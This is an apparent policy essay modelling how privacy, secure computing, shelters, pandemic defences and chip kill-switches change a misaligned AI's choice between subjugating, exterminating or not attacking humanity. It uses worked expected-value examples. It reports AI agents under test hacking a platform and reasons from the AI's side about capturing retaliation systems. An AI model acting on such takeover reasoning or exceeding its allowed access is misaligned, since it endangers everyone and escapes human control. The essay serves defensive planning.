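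Privacy can also make killing harder. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagines an AI that keeps a list of everyone who uses air filters, releases a virus to kill everyone else, and shoots the people on the list. The AI would need surveillance to compile the list. Privacy may also help people build defences. Buterin notes that people are more willing to share medical data if they know it will serve only one purpose. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people contain partly with thousands of air testers. They use cryptography to combine the readings without exposing the people who supplied them.

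Limits on surveillance systems deprive an AI of cameras and sensors it would otherwise inherit. These limits matter most in its first years in power, before it can build its own. They would also make survivors harder to find, so the argument applies somewhat less to them than to encryption. Buterin would rather protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") than hunt down every attacker, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack.

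Kokotajlo replies that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since giving everyone body armour isn't feasible. Some threats may need a similar approach, but that doesn't have to involve watching everyone. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, mentions that the United States now has a national policy on nucleic acid screening, which checks orders for synthetic DNA and RNA for dangerous sequences. Screening makes it harder to obtain a pathogen this way without giving an AI access to people's conversations. A limit on surveillance that also banned these checks would leave people more exposed to mass killing.

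Against manipulation, Buterin proposes more varied sources of information and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for false rumours and suspicious links on the user's phone. He thinks politicians, civil servants and some programmers are the most important people to protect, and that they could have such tools fairly soon. These tools would mainly make it harder for an AI to control people, but they would also make it harder to kill them if the AI had to talk them out of building defences.

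Kokotajlo doubts that anyone would have a trustworthy assistant nearly as capable as the AI persuading them. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why nobody has already built an AI that can talk people out of delusions caused by chatbots, if defensive AI keeps pace with harmful AI.

### Computers, supplies and weapons

Secure computer systems are a much better measure, at least where they run laboratories, power stations, factories and weapons, because an AI that couldn't hack them would find it harder both to rule people and to kill them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents lacked the ambition to take over completely and did not treat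 people as obstacles.

Suppose better security lowers the AI's chances of successfully subjugating or exterminating people by 15 percentage points each, starting from the unprepared population in the worked example. Attempting subjugation is then worth 71.5 to the AI and attempting extermination 65, so it still prefers to rule. After another 15-point reduction in each, they are worth 56.2 and 50, both less than the outside option of 60. The added security therefore deters a takeover without first making the AI prefer extermination to subjugation.

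Buterin expects computer security to favour defenders eventually, because programmers could use AI to find flaws before they release their software. He suggests holding the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. Security on private phones and laptops is more like encryption, because it mostly hides what people are doing.

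Home generators, stored food and infrastructure that people can run by hand all weaken an AI's threats to cut off supplies. Such infrastructure could also save lives in a blackout and keep hospitals and air filters running in a pandemic, but none of these measures protects against infection by itself.

Dispersed shelters with filtered air and food protect people against both kinds of takeover. The commenter who imagined the list of filter owners guesses that fewer than 1 percent of people would prepare this way, and thinks the AI could bomb their bunkers. One percent would be about 80 million people, so the AI would have to find many bunkers.

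Pandemic protection is the measure least exposed to the argument because it barely affects how hard people are to rule, but it covers only some ways of killing them. Buterin says his arguments about disease don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or *mirror life* (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), though he doubts that either could produce a sudden victory. In the worked example, protection lowered the AI's chance of successful extermination from 80 to 55 percent. If drones gave it a 70 percent chance, extermination would be worth 70, and the AI would still prefer it to ruling the prepared population, which is worth 66.5.

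Buterin proposes a way to retaliate without bombs. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a permission every week, and each permission would have to cover all the chips or none. He wants the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose most of its chips unless it had already stolen the means to sign or built chips that didn't need permission. It would therefore have a strong reason to capture the signing system first. A badly protected signing system might provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, as might weapons that an AI could disable in a surprise attack.

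In the table, "evidenced" means that data from human conflicts or existing AI systems support the direction of the effect. No data come from a misaligned AI in power. The evidence on encryption is indirect and comes from Syria, where the government chose its victims less precisely when it couldn't watch people online.

| Measure | Effect on subjugation | Effect on extermination | Effect on deterrence |
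|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption and privacy law | Harder (evidenced) | Very little, except that protected people are harder to find (reasoned) | Weak alone (reasoned) |
| Limits on surveillance systems | Harder in the first years (evidenced) | Survivors are harder to find (reasoned) | Weak alone (reasoned) |
| Resistance to manipulation | Harder (reasoned) | Harder while the AI needs human help (reasoned) | Moderate against early AIs (reasoned) |
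| Secure computer systems | Harder (evidenced) | Harder if the AI needs hacked equipment (reasoned) | Strong (reasoned) |
| Infrastructure that can run by hand | Harder to coerce people by cutting off supplies (reasoned) | Fewer deaths from blackouts, no direct effect on disease (reasoned) | Weak (reasoned) |
| Dispersed shelters with filtered air and food | Harder (reasoned) | Harder (reasoned) | Moderate if many people have them (reasoned) |
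| Protection against pandemics | Very little (reasoned) | Harder by disease, not by other means (reasoned) | Strong only if ruling is also hard (reasoned) |
| Ability to retaliate | Harder (reasoned) | Harder, but the AI may gain by striking first (reasoned) | Strong if it would survive a first strike (reasoned) |

### People who would seize power with AI

Privacy also protects people from human governments, companies and criminals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. For example, senior officials might gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking. The safeguards they recommend include rules against misuse, checks for AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone, and access to the most powerful systems for several parties. They also recommend that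 governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

These recommendations are about who controls AI, but limits on surveillance would help for a related reason. A coup leader who can read everyone's messages needs fewer informers and can arrest opponents before they organise. Unlike an AI with enough robots, he needs people to rule over, so he has little reason to exterminate humanity if they become hard to control. He might still massacre people in places he couldn't monitor, as earlier governments have.

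The worked example gives a rough idea of how large this benefit could be. Suppose the first round of anti-control measures also cuts a human group's chance of seizing power from 90 to 75 percent, and that the group's rule would be half as bad as extermination. The measures then reduce the expected harm of each human attempt by 0.075. Since they raised the expected harm from a displaced AI by 0.35, the benefit would offset that increase if there were nearly five human attempts for every AI attempt. If the measures also deterred half of the human attempts, four human attempts for every three AI attempts would be enough.

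The result is much more favourable to the measures if an AI can try ruling people first and kill them later. In that case, the measures raise the AI's expected harm by only 0.015, and one human attempt to seize power for every five AI attempts would be enough to justify them. Nobody knows the true ratio, but people have tried to seize power throughout recorded history. Even someone who thinks reverse displacement is fairly likely could therefore have good reason to keep privacy protections.

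### How the effect changes as AI grows stronger

The same measures can deter a weak AI and redirect a stronger one toward extermination. Suppose an early AI has a 70 percent chance of ruling an unprepared population and loses 10 points to monitoring. Anti-control measures reduce that chance to 55 percent and double the loss to 20 points. Because this AI has few robots, it would have only a 50 percent chance of succeeding at extermination. All three AIs in the table below have an outside option worth 60. The middle row repeats the worked example, and the AI in the last row is so strong that the measures hardly affect it.

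| AI | Value of subjugation without measures | Value of subjugation with measures | Value of extermination | Effect of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 61.4 | 36.1 | 50 | Deters takeover |
| Stronger | 86.8 | 66.5 | 80 | Switches it to extermination |
| Dominant | 101.0 | 99.5 | 99 | AI still chooses subjugation |

Even if the early AI only waits until it is stronger, the delay is valuable if people use it to protect themselves against mass killing or to build AI they can trust. If they don't, encryption that kept them safe at first could give the AI a reason to kill them a few years later.

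There may not be much time. Christiano warns that an out-of-control group of AIs could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario has AI improving itself explosively that year. Mowshowitz thinks many people have changed their forecasts too much, and advises also being ready for life to look mostly normal in 2029.

The measures that are quickest to adopt are often the ones the argument applies to most. A software update can give a billion people better encryption in weeks, but Davidson expects new physical infrastructure, which would include air filters in most buildings, to take years to roll out. If everyone builds defences as fast as they can, people may become hard to control well before they become hard to kill. Buterin's pause in computing could help close that gap, since he intends it to give people another year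 or two to prepare.

### Three possible rules

The rule that anti-control measures should be paired with protection against mass killing holds up well, because the two strengthen each other. Filters and vaccines force the AI to find the people it wants to kill, and privacy makes them harder to find. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that Buterin has put $40 million into secure hardware, biodefence and cybersecurity, which is roughly such a combination. But the protection has to cover the AI's best remaining way to kill. A programme that stopped every pathogen but ignored drones could leave the AI's choice unchanged.

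When measures against control and measures against mass killing compete for money, it is safer to start with those against killing. In the worked example, a programme that started with measures against control and ran out of money halfway would raise the expected harm from 0.45 to 0.80. If it started with measures against killing, the expected harm would stay at 0.45, because the AI would still rule people with the same chance of success. The safer order therefore wouldn't reduce the expected harm from this AI until the measures against control began, but it would help immediately against an AI that already preferred to kill.

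The rule needs an exception for Buterin's three conditions. Air sensors and vaccine factories require secure computers, independent operators and people willing to pay for them, so those protections against control must come before the sensors and factories or alongside them. The rule also has little bearing on privacy law, which doesn't compete with air filters for much money. It applies best to a funder choosing between, for example, a new encrypted messaging network and better ventilation in schools, which would reduce ordinary illness even if no AI ever attacked.

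*Deliberately weakening people would be a mistake.* Removing encryption or building a surveillance system would make people easier to rule, for an AI and for any human group that gained control of it. The safety valve could justify this only under the narrow conditions in the last section, which nobody could check beforehand.

Keeping existing protections doesn't require promoting every new form of resistance. The hardest case is helping people train powerful AI in secret on their own computers. Such help would give a ruling AI its strongest reason to fear the whole population, and a secret project might itself produce a misaligned AI. A government could decline to support such projects, or restrict the largest ones, without reading anyone's messages.
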